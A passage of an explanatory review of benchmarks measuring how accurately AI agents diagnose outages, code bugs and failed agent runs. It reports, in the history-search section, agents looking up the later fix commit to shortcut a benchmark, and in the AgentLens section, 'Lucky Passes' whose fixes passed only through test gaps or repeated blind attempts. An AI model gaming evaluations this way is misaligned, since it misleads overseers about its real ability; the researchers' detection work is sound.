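|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ, Qwen | 86.8% | 82.0% | 59.6% | 42.9% |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 89.5% | 79.8% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
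| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 85.5% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 57.1% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 88.2% | 88.6% | 96.8% | 85.7% |

Sonnet showed little of this decline. On short chains it was barely better than Qwen in the same agent, so paying more for Sonnet helped most with faults that an engineer would also have found hard to trace. The last column is less reliable because its percentages suggest only about 21 incidents, each of which changes the result by almost five points. The drop from three links to four is based on more cases and appears for all three agents that used Qwen.

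Among the agents that work step by step, failed runs took more steps than successful ones, by up to 11 on average. Stopping unusually long runs may therefore save money without losing many correct answers.

### Tests that ask for more than a place

In both studies, an agent could score by naming one component. Three other 2026 benchmarks ask for more, and scores on them are lower.

*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) contains 59 tasks drawn from IBM's ITBench dataset and an extension of it. Each task is a snapshot of an incident in a system that runs on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many machines. The agent has to list every independent root cause, and it scores zero if it misses one. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct. In the invented incident, an agent that named both the database setting and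 the payment service would score 0.5, and one that named only the payment service would score 0.

Claude Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch in May with 47%. By late November the leader on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page was GPT-5.6 Sol with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. Agents lost some marks because of the test's construction. They sometimes found the tool that had injected the fault, which wouldn't exist in production, and listed it as an extra cause.

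*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' explanations of faults in a running system. Agents worked on 90 problems, submitting a written diagnosis and then attempting a repair. A language-model judge answered nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, covering where the fault began, what it was, and how far its effects reached. A diagnosis needed a score of at least 7/9 to pass. The judge agreed with a human expert 95% of the time on a sample of 100 diagnoses, which makes it one of the better-checked judges in the field.

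| Agent and model | Diagnoses passed, quiet system | With unrelated disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% |

The disturbances were brief, harmless events such as a program restarting or a few lost requests. Clark and colleagues injected two kinds every five minutes. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, and some then dismissed real evidence because it did not fit. Real systems always have some background disturbances, so the right-hand column is the better guide to accuracy in production.

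Unfamiliar faults reduced scores even more. In a quiet system, 74.5% of Claude Code's diagnoses passed on the 34 problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 38.5% passed on 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data, but every run of Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise figure. Claude Code's score on them rose to 51.3% when Clark and colleagues added disturbances, though the disturbances are unlikely to have helped.

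The lowest scores are in *ORCA-Bench*, for which Gong, Choi and colleagues ran a shopping application with 19 services for six days and built 1,079 tasks from it. Agents could read the source code and query the telemetry as an engineer would. Some tasks had several overlapping faults, and some had none, to test whether an agent would invent one. In the medium-difficulty setting, the best of five leading models identified every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, where the agent was told only something like "users are reporting site issues", the best model did so in 10%. Removing access to the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

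ORCA-Bench comes mainly from Traversal, a company that sells incident-diagnosis software. The paper argues in its summary that general models would do even worse in a real company, partly because real systems are larger and change constantly, which is plausible. It also argues this because the agents began without a company's accumulated knowledge. But that is a reason to expect better results at any firm that gives its agent past incident reports and troubleshooting guides, because the benchmark withheld such help.

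### Why the scores range from about 25% to 90%

The best results on these tests look contradictory until the scoring rules stand beside them.

| Test | What an answer must get right | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The faulty service | 90.0% |
| RCAtlas (Bi and colleagues) | One true cause, in first place | 88.9% |
| SREGym (Clark and colleagues) | Origin, nature and extent of the fault | 72.6%, or 62.6% with disturbances |
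| ITBench-AA (Artificial Analysis) | Every cause, with a penalty for extra ones | 56.2% |
| OpenRCA (LLM Stats) | Every requested item of place, type and time | 34.9% |
| ORCA-Bench (Gong and colleagues) | Every cause, at medium difficulty | 25.3% |

Part of the spread in reported accuracy comes from how much of the diagnosis must be right to count as correct. An agent might name the right place in 80% of incidents, the right type of fault in 60%, and the right start time in 60%. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right in 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 29% of incidents. One team could truthfully report 80% for this agent by scoring only the place, and another could report 29% by requiring all three.

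Actual models show a similar spread. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, named a true cause first in 86.7% of the RCAtlas incidents, but it scored no higher than 52.5% on ITBench-AA. RCAtlas includes some incidents from the stricter benchmarks. Codex with two inexpensive models averaged 80.0% on the five from ITBench and 65.5% on the 14 from OpenRCA. These are small samples of screened cases, but they suggest that the incidents are easier to diagnose than the headline scores on those benchmarks imply.

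Accuracy also depends on what the agent is told at the start. In RCAtlas, the agent receives a list of components, typically about 29, and the time of the incident. With ORCA-Bench's vaguest reports, the agent has to work out which part of the site is failing before it can look for the cause. OpenRCA's prompts list the possible answers, but its scoring allows no mistakes.

Test builders also choose which incidents to leave out. Fang and colleagues dropped faults that users would not notice, and Bi and colleagues dropped those with no visible evidence. Both choices make comparisons between agents fairer, but they raise scores above what a company would see if it sent every alert to an agent.

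For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, the first two rows are reasonable guides if the diagnosis only determines which team to alert. If an engineer will change a production system because of the diagnosis, a better guide is a score for the whole explanation, measured when unrelated problems are also present. The best such score here is 62.6%, from Sonnet 4.6. That model is no longer among the strongest, so current agents may do better.

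### Does the model or the agent limit accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a disappointing agent would improve more with a stronger model or with a redesign of the program around the model. Lu and colleagues call the model the "dominant lever" among the best agents. Bi and colleagues cite work by Kim and others that traces recurring errors to the agents' shared design rather than to the model.

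The model mattered more than the agent only when the comparison was limited to the best agents. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet added 10.8 points to ThinkDepth.ai's score, while the three best agents differed by only 2 points when they all used Qwen. Across all nine agents, however, scores differed by 37 points with the same model. The kinds of mistakes also depended more on the agent than on the model. The comparison between models covers only one pair in one agent, so a different pair could have given a much larger or smaller gain.

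A poor design can limit accuracy no matter how good the model is. DecompRCA's program gives the model at most 15 candidates, and the true cause was among them in only 57.8% of the RCAtlas incidents, so even a perfect model could not score higher than that. A better model helps more when the design lets it reach the evidence. Replacing Luna with Sol added 18 points in Codex and 14 in the SQL agent. Giving either model more time to reason added only 2 to 4 points, partly because the model ran more queries without changing its answer.

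Some designs work well with one model and poorly with another. RCA-Agent scored 63.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 32.2% with Luna, partly because the agent's program discards very long outputs and Luna tended to print whole tables. In OpenRCA's 2025 results, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the models that read a sample of the data directly but the worst of those in RCA-agent, where it rarely used error messages to correct its own code.

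A fixed design can work well when it fits the faults. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) replaced the agent with ordinary code that collects and organizes evidence. A small decision model, Jev, only chooses from options the code supplies. It picks the component that looks like the origin and the item of evidence that best supports that choice. The system made five attempts at each of 21 older SREGym faults, and 80 of the 105 diagnoses passed (76.2%). The median diagnosis took 14.6 seconds, and all 105 cost about 15 cents in Jev fees.

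Much of this success is due to the collecting code. In one incident, it detected that a program was running with a 16-megabyte memory limit although its settings specified 256, and it found the rule that had changed the limit. Jev only had to pick that item. The team that wrote the code also maintains the benchmark, so the checks may work better on these faults than on faults in other systems. Sixteen faults passed on every attempt and five failed on every attempt, so rerunning the pipeline would not change the results, whereas rerunning Luna might correct a miss.

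These results suggest checking the agent's access to evidence before paying for a better model. An engineer can take a few past incidents, find the log line or metric that revealed each cause, and see whether the agent could have retrieved it. A stronger model will probably not help if the agent could not retrieve the evidence, but it is worth trying if the agent retrieved the evidence and still chose the wrong cause. Adding checks to the existing agent is another option, and Lu and colleagues gained 3.5 to 35.1 points this way.

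### How engineers compare

Whether an accuracy of 70% is good enough to deploy an agent depends on how accurate engineers are with the same data. In a 2025 comparison by Szandała, language models scored between 44% and 58%, and engineers scored 62%. Since the engineers also missed more than a third, it would be wrong to judge agents against a standard of perfect accuracy.

That comparison is weak evidence of whether engineers or AI would do better now, because its models are at least a year old. The engineers' 62% also shouldn't be compared directly with the 87% that Codex reached with Sol in RCAtlas, since the incidents and the rules differ. RCAtlas had no human entrants and the SREGym results cover only agents, so these benchmarks can be used to compare agents with each other but not with the person on call.

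A fair comparison between engineers and AI agents would be hard to arrange. Engineers who know a system remember what broke last month, which team released something that morning, and which alarms are always false, but they can't use that knowledge in a benchmark. A strict time limit would heavily favor an agent, which can read millions of rows of telemetry in a few minutes. A company can avoid most of these problems by using its own recent incidents. It would give the agent only the data that existed when the alarm sounded, then score the agent's answer and the on-call engineer's first written diagnosis against the cause that the later investigation established.

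### Companies' accounts of their own agents

In a survey described in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), 62% of IT professionals said they use AI agents to diagnose outages, and 56% said they cannot measure the quality of the output. Companies' published accounts of their own deployments give some evidence of quality, but most of the numbers in them measure something other than accuracy.

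*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts, from the team behind Kiro, an Amazon Web Services coding product. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. It had ruled out several explanations, but the engineer on call still had to decide whether the cause was a bug or a shortage of capacity. The diagnosis was useful, though it would not count as a solved case on most of the benchmarks above. It is also only one incident, which the team chose to write about. Somarouthu also reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Such calls are unlikely to make an outage worse, but the figure does not measure whether the agent's diagnoses are correct.

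Microsoft uses an agent called SuperDRI to troubleshoot its Azure data services. According to Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues in *SuperDRI*, the agent draws on a map of problems and diagnostic steps extracted from more than 1,300 past incidents. Public benchmarks leave out this kind of company knowledge, which may help a great deal with recurring problems. But the number of incidents used to build the map does not show how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

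Even when a company publishes an accuracy figure, it can mislead by counting only the incidents the agent diagnosed. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, its agent offers a diagnosis for 40, and engineers confirm 30 of those. The company can report 75% accuracy, although the confirmed diagnoses cover only 30% of its incidents. Some of the confirmed diagnoses may also be wrong, because an engineer who reads the agent's diagnosis before recording the official cause may simply adopt it.

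Fixing an outage is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct. In SREGym, agents that had submitted a wrong diagnosis still fixed the problem in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and others tried different fixes until one worked. A company will overstate an agent's accuracy if it counts every incident resolved after the agent's report as a correct diagnosis.

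In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which sells Claude, describes the model as superhuman at reading logs and traces during incidents. But Palcuie also reports that Claude still struggles to tell causes from things that merely happened at the same time, and that it can't yet replace an engineer's judgment.

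## Accuracy on bugs in code, research experiments and AI agents' runs

Unlike someone handling an outage, an engineer debugging source code can study a program that stays the same, rerun it on the input that failed, change one line, and see whether the failure goes away. If it does, the proposed cause is proven by Zeller's standard. An agent with its own copy of the code can run this test without putting customers at risk.

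A working fix is only a partial check on a root-cause analysis, because the fix may work around the defect without removing it or pass the available tests by luck.

Some bugs are also very hard to reproduce. A distributed system, which is a program that runs on many machines and has to keep their data consistent, may fail only when several machines restart in a particular order. Often no test triggers the failure when the investigation begins, so an agent has to reason from the code and a bug report, much as it would from telemetry.

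### Finding the faulty lines in distributed systems

For *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, including Kubernetes, Kafka and ZooKeeper. An AI agent receives the original bug report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix. It must return the file, function and line range of each block of code that caused the failure. It may read the code and run quick commands, but it may not repair the bug, and its instructions discourage long tests. The benchmark therefore measures diagnosis with little of the feedback that a fix would provide.

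To establish the correct answer for each bug, three annotators separately read the bug report, the fix and the surrounding code, then marked the smallest stretch of the old code that contained the defect. They left out tests, tidying and extra safety checks that the programmer had added in the same commit. They then resolved their disagreements to produce a final set of 219 blocks, with a median length of four lines. The correct answer for 46% of the bugs included more than one block.

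The annotators' separate answers remain for only 51 of the bugs. On those, the annotators agreed closely about the files (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.919, where 1 is perfect agreement) and slightly less about the functions (0.866). Jiang and colleagues also scored the annotators against each other on blocks, and they matched about 86% of the time. The annotators disagreed at times even though they had already seen the fix, so an agent should not be expected to score 100%.

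One ZooKeeper bug shows why the task is hard. ZooKeeper keeps shared data identical on a group of servers, which elect a leader to coordinate changes. In this failure, the leader, server C, wrote a change to its disk, but servers A and B restarted before receiving it and formed a new group without C. When C restarted, it replayed the change from its disk, so it held data that A and B lacked. The bug report is mostly about leader elections, and agents tended to search the election code. The defect is in the ordinary shutdown function, which keeps the old database in memory instead of clearing it. An agent can find plenty of relevant code in the election folder and write a coherent explanation without opening the file with the defect.

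Jiang and colleagues ran 17 combinations of model and harness on every bug, three times each. Their main score, block coverage, is the share of the labelled blocks that the agent found. Block precision is the share of the blocks it named that were correct. An agent could raise its coverage by naming half the program, so neither score is very informative alone. Most runs used Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command line and little else.

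| Model and harness | Right file | Block coverage | Block precision | Bugs with unstable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Mini-SWE-Agent | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex CLI | 65.7% | 49.9% | 52.7% | 16% |
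| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mini-SWE-Agent | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 28% |

The top two models scored too closely for a test of 120 bugs to show which is better. Both found most of the faulty code, but about half of the code they named was not faulty. GPT-6 Astra listed 3.3 blocks per diagnosis on average, while the correct answer averages 1.8. That is a manageable amount for an engineer to read, and far less than a system with millions of lines, but the engineer can't assume that every listed block is part of the cause.

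The written explanation can also mention faulty functions that the model's list of faulty code omits. GPT-6 Astra's explanations mentioned 83.3% of the labelled functions, but its lists included only 59.8%. Some of those mentions may have been in passing. Even so, if a reader finds nothing wrong in the listed lines, the other functions in the explanation are a good place to look next.

Using more computation did not reliably increase coverage. Kimi K2.6 processed about 2.8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run and reached 62.0% coverage, while GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6% with about 130,000 tokens.

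The harness mainly changed how many blocks the model named. With GPT-5.2-Codex, coverage was 9.6 percentage points lower in Codex CLI than in Mini-SWE-Agent. But Codex CLI, the command-line version of the agent that did best on the RCAtlas incidents, named 1.6 blocks per diagnosis instead of 2.3, and a larger share of them were correct. A team might prefer Codex CLI if it wants a short list to act on, or Mini-SWE-Agent if it wants to miss as little as possible.

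### Do the labels reject good answers?

The labels come from the programmers' repairs, but other repairs may be possible. In the ZooKeeper case, a programmer could have added a check at the later step where the servers compare their data. Jiang and colleagues do not count that location as correct, because the check would hide the inconsistency without removing its cause.

They tested whether this strictness distorts the scores. Of 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that had scored zero, they found that four explained the whole failure correctly but attributed it to a different, plausible place. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete. They also gave two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a sample of missed blocks from all 17 combinations, along with the historical fixes. Both reviewers agreed that the agent had found the defect in 4.5% of the misses. Counting those would add 2.3 points to block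 coverage.

GPT-6 Astra alone would have accepted 16.3% of the misses, which would add 7.2 points. The correction is uncertain because the two reviewers' verdicts had a kappa of only 0.36. Even the larger correction would leave a substantial share of the faulty code unfound.

A small repair experiment suggests that the scores matter in practice. Jiang and colleagues took six bugs for which GPT-5.4 had produced both a diagnosis with full coverage and one with none. They gave a repair agent the good diagnosis, the bad one or no diagnosis, and let it try each bug three times in each condition. The agent edited the labelled code in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 with no diagnosis and none with the bad one. The good diagnosis also cut the average cost of an attempt from $2.02 to $1.34. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be chance, but the gap between good and bad diagnoses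 is large even for so few bugs. The experiment did not measure how many patches worked.

### How much depends on the bug report

The wording of the bug report made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues sorted the bugs by whether the report's text names a faulty function, only a faulty file or class (a named group of functions), or none of the faulty code. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running at the crash), GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 94.8% when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% when it named none of the faulty code. Results were worse still on the seven bugs where a stack trace pointed to a different component and the text gave no help, with 12 of the 17 combinations staying below 40%.

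An engineer cannot use this finding directly to decide which diagnoses to trust, because nobody knows whether a new report names the faulty function until the bug is solved. Of the 120 reports, 96 mention some piece of code by name, but 82 do not name the exact function at fault. A company that tests an agent on its old bugs can sort the reports by whether they named the faulty function, and may find that the agent's average score comes largely from those that did.

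Agents also seldom recovered from a poor start. In the 124 runs that Jiang and colleagues examined, agents succeeded in 71 of the 98 where the files in the final diagnosis were among the first two source files opened, and in 9 of the other 26. Part of this gap must come from easy bugs, where the right file is obvious from the beginning. But the pattern also fits the researchers' reading of the runs, in which an agent that found code matching the symptom usually kept building on that explanation instead of asking what had happened earlier.

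Running the agent again helped only a little, because most of GPT-6 Astra's omissions recurred in every attempt. Picking the best of three attempts on each bug, which would require knowing the answers, would have raised coverage only from 72.6% to 76.5%. For 14 of the bugs, coverage did vary by more than 20 percentage points between attempts, so a second run would sometimes have found what the first one missed.

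### When the answer is in the project's history

Old bugs are convenient for testing, but their fixes are usually public. In early runs, Jiang and colleagues found agents searching the project's history for the later commit that fixed the bug. The folder names also contained the bug's original number, which made the commit easier to find. The researchers removed all later commits, renamed the folders, and scanned every run for the number. The scan flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts before the later commits were removed, and 4 afterwards. They discarded and reran the flagged attempts.

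A company that tests an agent on bugs from the company's past needs to do the same. Otherwise the agent may score well by looking up the fix, which it can't do for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

A model could also recall a fix from its training data. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the bug reports, without the code, for 66 bugs whose reports did not name an exact faulty file or function. It named 21.1% of the faulty functions, compared with 46.7% when it could read the code. Adding the bug's original number did not improve the result. Older bugs, which had been public for longer, were no easier for the models. These checks can't rule out memory entirely, but they suggest that most of the score comes from reading the code.

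### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

The effect of the bug report raises the question of whether models find bugs by working out what the code does or by relying on surface cues such as names and comments. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models* by changing the surface of a program without changing its behavior.

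They started with 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a description of what it should do. Into each program they inserted a simple fault on one line, for example a loop that stops one step too early or a plus sign changed to a minus. They then asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. Whenever a model was right, they rewrote the program in ways that left both its behavior and the fault unchanged, and asked the same model again. The rewrites included:

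- adding code that never runs
- replacing comments with misleading ones
- giving variables misleading names
- changing the order of the functions.

In 78% of cases, the model failed to find the fault it had found before. Code that never runs was especially damaging, alone reducing average accuracy to about 20%.

In one example, a program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The inserted fault makes a loop stop one row too early, so the program overlooks some attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the faulty line. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function from "solveNQueens" to "howManyQueens", renamed the variable "board" to "final_result", and added a comment wrongly describing one function as counting the queens. After these changes, the model blamed a harmless line near the end that adds a solution to the list of results.

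Models were also better at locating faults near the start of a program. The researchers placed faults in all four quarters of the programs, but 56% of those that models located correctly were in the first quarter and only 6% in the last. The same fault is no harder to understand near the end of a file than near the beginning, so this is further evidence that the models were not following the program's logic throughout.

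The 78% figure probably overstates how much the models relied on surface cues. The test includes only faults that a model initially got right, and some of those answers would have been lucky or unstable, so the model would get some wrong on a second attempt even if the program hadn't changed. Misleading comments are also an unusually harsh test, because programmers expect comments to be true and might be fooled too. Code that never runs is a fairer test, because it adds no false information about the program.

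The models also had to answer from a single reading. A current agent could run the queens program on a small board, notice one queen attacking another, and trace the mistake. Misleading names would affect such an agent much less, but they could still matter on a large distributed system, where agents depend on searching for names to decide which files to read.

Haroon and colleagues found that newer versions of Claude and Gemini were only 1–2% better than their predecessors, and concluded that recent progress had done little to improve this kind of reasoning. Models have since become much better at finding bugs in general. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, coverage rose from 42.1% with o4-mini to 72.6% with GPT-6 Astra in the same harness. Those tests do not measure whether the newer models rely less on surface cues, because they compare different bugs rather than two versions of the same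 one. A team can easily repeat the rewriting test by renaming variables in the code for a few bugs it has already solved, adding unused code, and checking whether its agent still finds the fault.

### Bugs in research experiments

A bug in a machine-learning experiment may not cause a crash or an error message. The experiment finishes with wrong or disappointing results, and a researcher has to decide whether the idea or the code was bad. Each wrong guess can waste a lot of computing time.

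OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation tests models on 41 bugs from the company's own research, the same bugs mentioned earlier in the discussion of unsolvable problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41. OpenAI describes this as a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, so a model that solves most of them could save a lot of time. The bugs also come from private experiments, so their answers are less likely to have been available to the model online than the answers to public bugs.

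The set leaves out any bugs that everybody gave up on, so the fact that somebody solved every bug in it doesn't mean the researchers would have scored 100%. The model also has to both find and resolve each bug, so the score doesn't measure how often the model found the cause but failed to fix it, or fixed the problem without understanding it.

The evaluation also includes six tasks based on real experiments in which OpenAI's staff had found either misbehavior by an AI model or a flaw in its training environment. The model under test examines the experiment and has to rediscover the problem without any hint about what to look for. These tasks are closer to the vaguest incident reports in ORCA-Bench than to ordinary bug reports, because the model has to notice that something is wrong before explaining it.

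GPT-6 Astra's score was below the level that OpenAI uses as a rough indicator of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category in its safety framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in that category in November 2026. The rating covers overall ability to do AI research, so it doesn't measure debugging alone, but it does mean that OpenAI has since surpassed the model that scored 78% in this area.

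### Explaining why an AI agent failed

An engineer can investigate an AI agent's failed run as a software failure, using the agent's trajectory as evidence. Many systems divide the work between several agents, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. In those systems, the engineer has to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 such systems, with the responsible agent and the decisive step labelled in each. The decisive step is the earliest one at which replacing a wrong action with a right one would have turned the failure into a success, the same counterfactual test applied earlier to a connection limit. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only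 14.2%. The models tested are now old, so these figures are more useful for the gap between them than as a guide to current accuracy.

Accuracy is lower for steps than for agents partly because a run has more steps to choose from. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess finds the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. Compared with those rates, 54% accuracy for the agent is about twice chance, and 14% for the step is seven times chance. An accuracy of 14% is still of little use to an engineer who wants to know what to change.

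The step is also harder to find because a decisive mistake can look reasonable. Jiang and colleagues compared two attempts by the same model, Hunyuan3, at another ZooKeeper bug that involved leader elections. In one attempt, the model searched the server logs for messages about election states, followed them into the code that manages connections, and blamed the wrong component. In the other, it searched the same logs for errors and exceptions, found the decisive one, and identified the faulty function. Searching for election messages is a sensible way to investigate an election problem, so a reviewer who judged each step separately would probably have approved it and objected only to the wrong conclusion many steps later.

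Comparing a failed run with a successful one can help, as it did for Cleve and Zeller with their sorting program. But two runs of an agent differ in far more ways than two runs of an ordinary program. Jiang and colleagues compared the first five commands in GPT-5.4's three attempts at each of 120 bugs. The commands differed on every bug, but many of the differences were trivial, such as the order of two commands. The attempts began with different source files on only 29 bugs. An engineer who lists every difference between a good run and a bad one will therefore find many that had no effect.

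The most reliable way to identify the step that made a run fail is to restart the run just before the suspected step, replace the action, and let the agent continue. One success proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Suppose the suspected step is a search, and the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 restarts with a new search but in only 2 of 10 with the original. The search clearly made a difference, but it did not decide the outcome by itself. A label that marks one step as decisive leaves out this uncertainty, and two careful annotators could choose different steps for the same run.

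To restart an agent's run partway through, an engineer needs the transcript and must also restore any files or databases the agent had changed to their state at that point. This is practical when the agent worked on a copy of the code, but much harder when it acted on a live system. A team that expects to investigate its agents' failures should therefore save the state of the files along with the messages, so that it can test explanations of those failures.

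## Whether correct answers rest on real evidence

In most of the accuracy figures above, an agent gets full credit for naming the right cause, whether or not it found any evidence. Some of those answers are guesses, and several 2026 studies estimate how common such guesses are.

### The right service with the wrong path

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 incidents and marked each step by which the failure spread. They knew which fault had been injected, so they could start there and verify each effect in turn until they reached the symptom. In the invented incident, an evaluator who knows that the connection limit fell at 14:02 would look for queued requests at the inventory service, then failures at cart, then errors at the front end. Working backwards from the front end's errors is riskier, because the payment service's retries rise at the same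 time and look like a possible cause.

Eleven leading models identified the exact set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, and connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5% of all cases. In about one in five of the cases where a model found a faulty service, it did not correctly show how the fault had reached users.

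Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness across their 500 ticket-booking incidents. Even when it named the right service, no combination of agent and model averaged more than 0.67 on Edge F1. An agent would get about that score on the invented incident by reporting three links, two of them correct. The true paths are partly a matter of judgment, but two reviewers each accepted about 97% of them. The two studies share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from separate teams.

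Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet, a stronger model, raised its accuracy at finding the right service by 10.8 points but barely improved the paths it drew when it was correct. Edge F1 on correct runs rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. This comparison may be unfair to Sonnet, because its correct runs probably include harder incidents that Qwen got wrong. Over all incidents, Edge F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

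Lu and colleagues also checked whether each step followed up the relevant services that the previous query had revealed. Sonnet did so at least partly in 54.3% of steps, and Qwen in 24.9%. Sonnet's investigations may therefore have improved on Qwen's by more than the paths in the final reports suggest.

An agent that gets a link wrong may still have found real evidence for the cause. The agents in this study drew their paths at the end of the run and didn't have to check each link with a query. An agent might find in the database's logs that connections had run out, which is good evidence for the cause, and then fill in the rest of the path from general knowledge of shopping sites. An engineer reading its report could reasonably act on the database setting but should not assume that the agent had checked the path.

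### Correct answers with little evidence behind them

Kwok and colleagues measured what agents had inspected instead of what they reported. The faults in their benchmark, DataTrace, are in data systems like the one behind the revenue dashboard with the old exchange rates. The benchmark treats each table, query, test and log as an object in a graph and records which objects the agent opens. For each fault, it has one accepted path of evidence, and the main measure is how much of that path the agent covered:

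Evidence recall = objects on the accepted path that the agent inspected ÷ all objects on that path

The accepted path in the exchange-rate case has three objects: the rates, the payments that use them, and the revenue table. The careful agent covered all three, while the agent that guessed covered one. Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if its evidence recall is below one half. They ran seven models on 64 tasks, twice each.

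| Model | Correct | Correct and grounded | Lucky guesses, as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

The stronger models were right far more often, but their correct answers were not clearly better supported by evidence. The differences in the last column are well within the margin of error, which is wide because the tasks came from only 13 data systems. A team that switches to a more accurate model can expect fewer wrong answers, but not necessarily a smaller share of guesses among the correct ones.

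All 75 lucky guesses came from incidents with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test, where they made up 23% of the 326 correct answers. On incidents where a number was wrong but nothing raised an error, all 105 correct answers were grounded. This is probably because error messages often contain a clue to the cause. In an early trial with renamed columns, the error showed the offending column, and GPT-5 found the right cause every time, usually without inspecting much else.

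Kwok and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the logs and replacing the precise symptom with a general category. GPT-5 mini's lucky guesses fell from 15% of runs to zero, but its accuracy also fell, from 35% to 10%. In a separate test, withholding only the logs barely changed GPT-5's accuracy, so the wording of the symptom seems to matter more.

"Lucky" is too harsh a label for some of these answers, because an error that names a missing column is evidence, and an experienced engineer might also go straight from the message to the cause. The benchmark also accepts only one path for each fault. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route from the symptom to the cause and still cover less than half of the accepted evidence. But an agent that skipped nearly half of the path would count as grounded, so the true share of poorly supported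 answers could be higher or lower than the share in the table.

Training can make a model's correct answers more likely to rest on evidence. Kwok and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for inspecting the evidence as well as for giving the right answer. The share of its correct answers that were grounded in evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Training the same model to imitate example investigations lowered both figures, and more than half of its correct answers were then lucky guesses.

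### Working fixes that came from disorderly runs

Coding agents can also succeed without a sound investigation. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 runs in which an agent's fix passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. For each issue, they merged several successful runs into a map of known good approaches. They scored each remaining successful run on how well it matched the map and whether it moved sensibly from reading the code to editing it to testing the result.

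Of the successful runs, 10.7% were classed as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, never tested its fix or repeated failed attempts until one worked. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 18.7%, and an unusually large number of its Lucky Passes were short runs with no testing.

| What happened in the Lucky Passes | Share |
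|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one passed | 34.4% |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 33.6% |
| A short run with no testing | 15.6% |
| An unusual but valid approach | 12.3% |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 4.1% |

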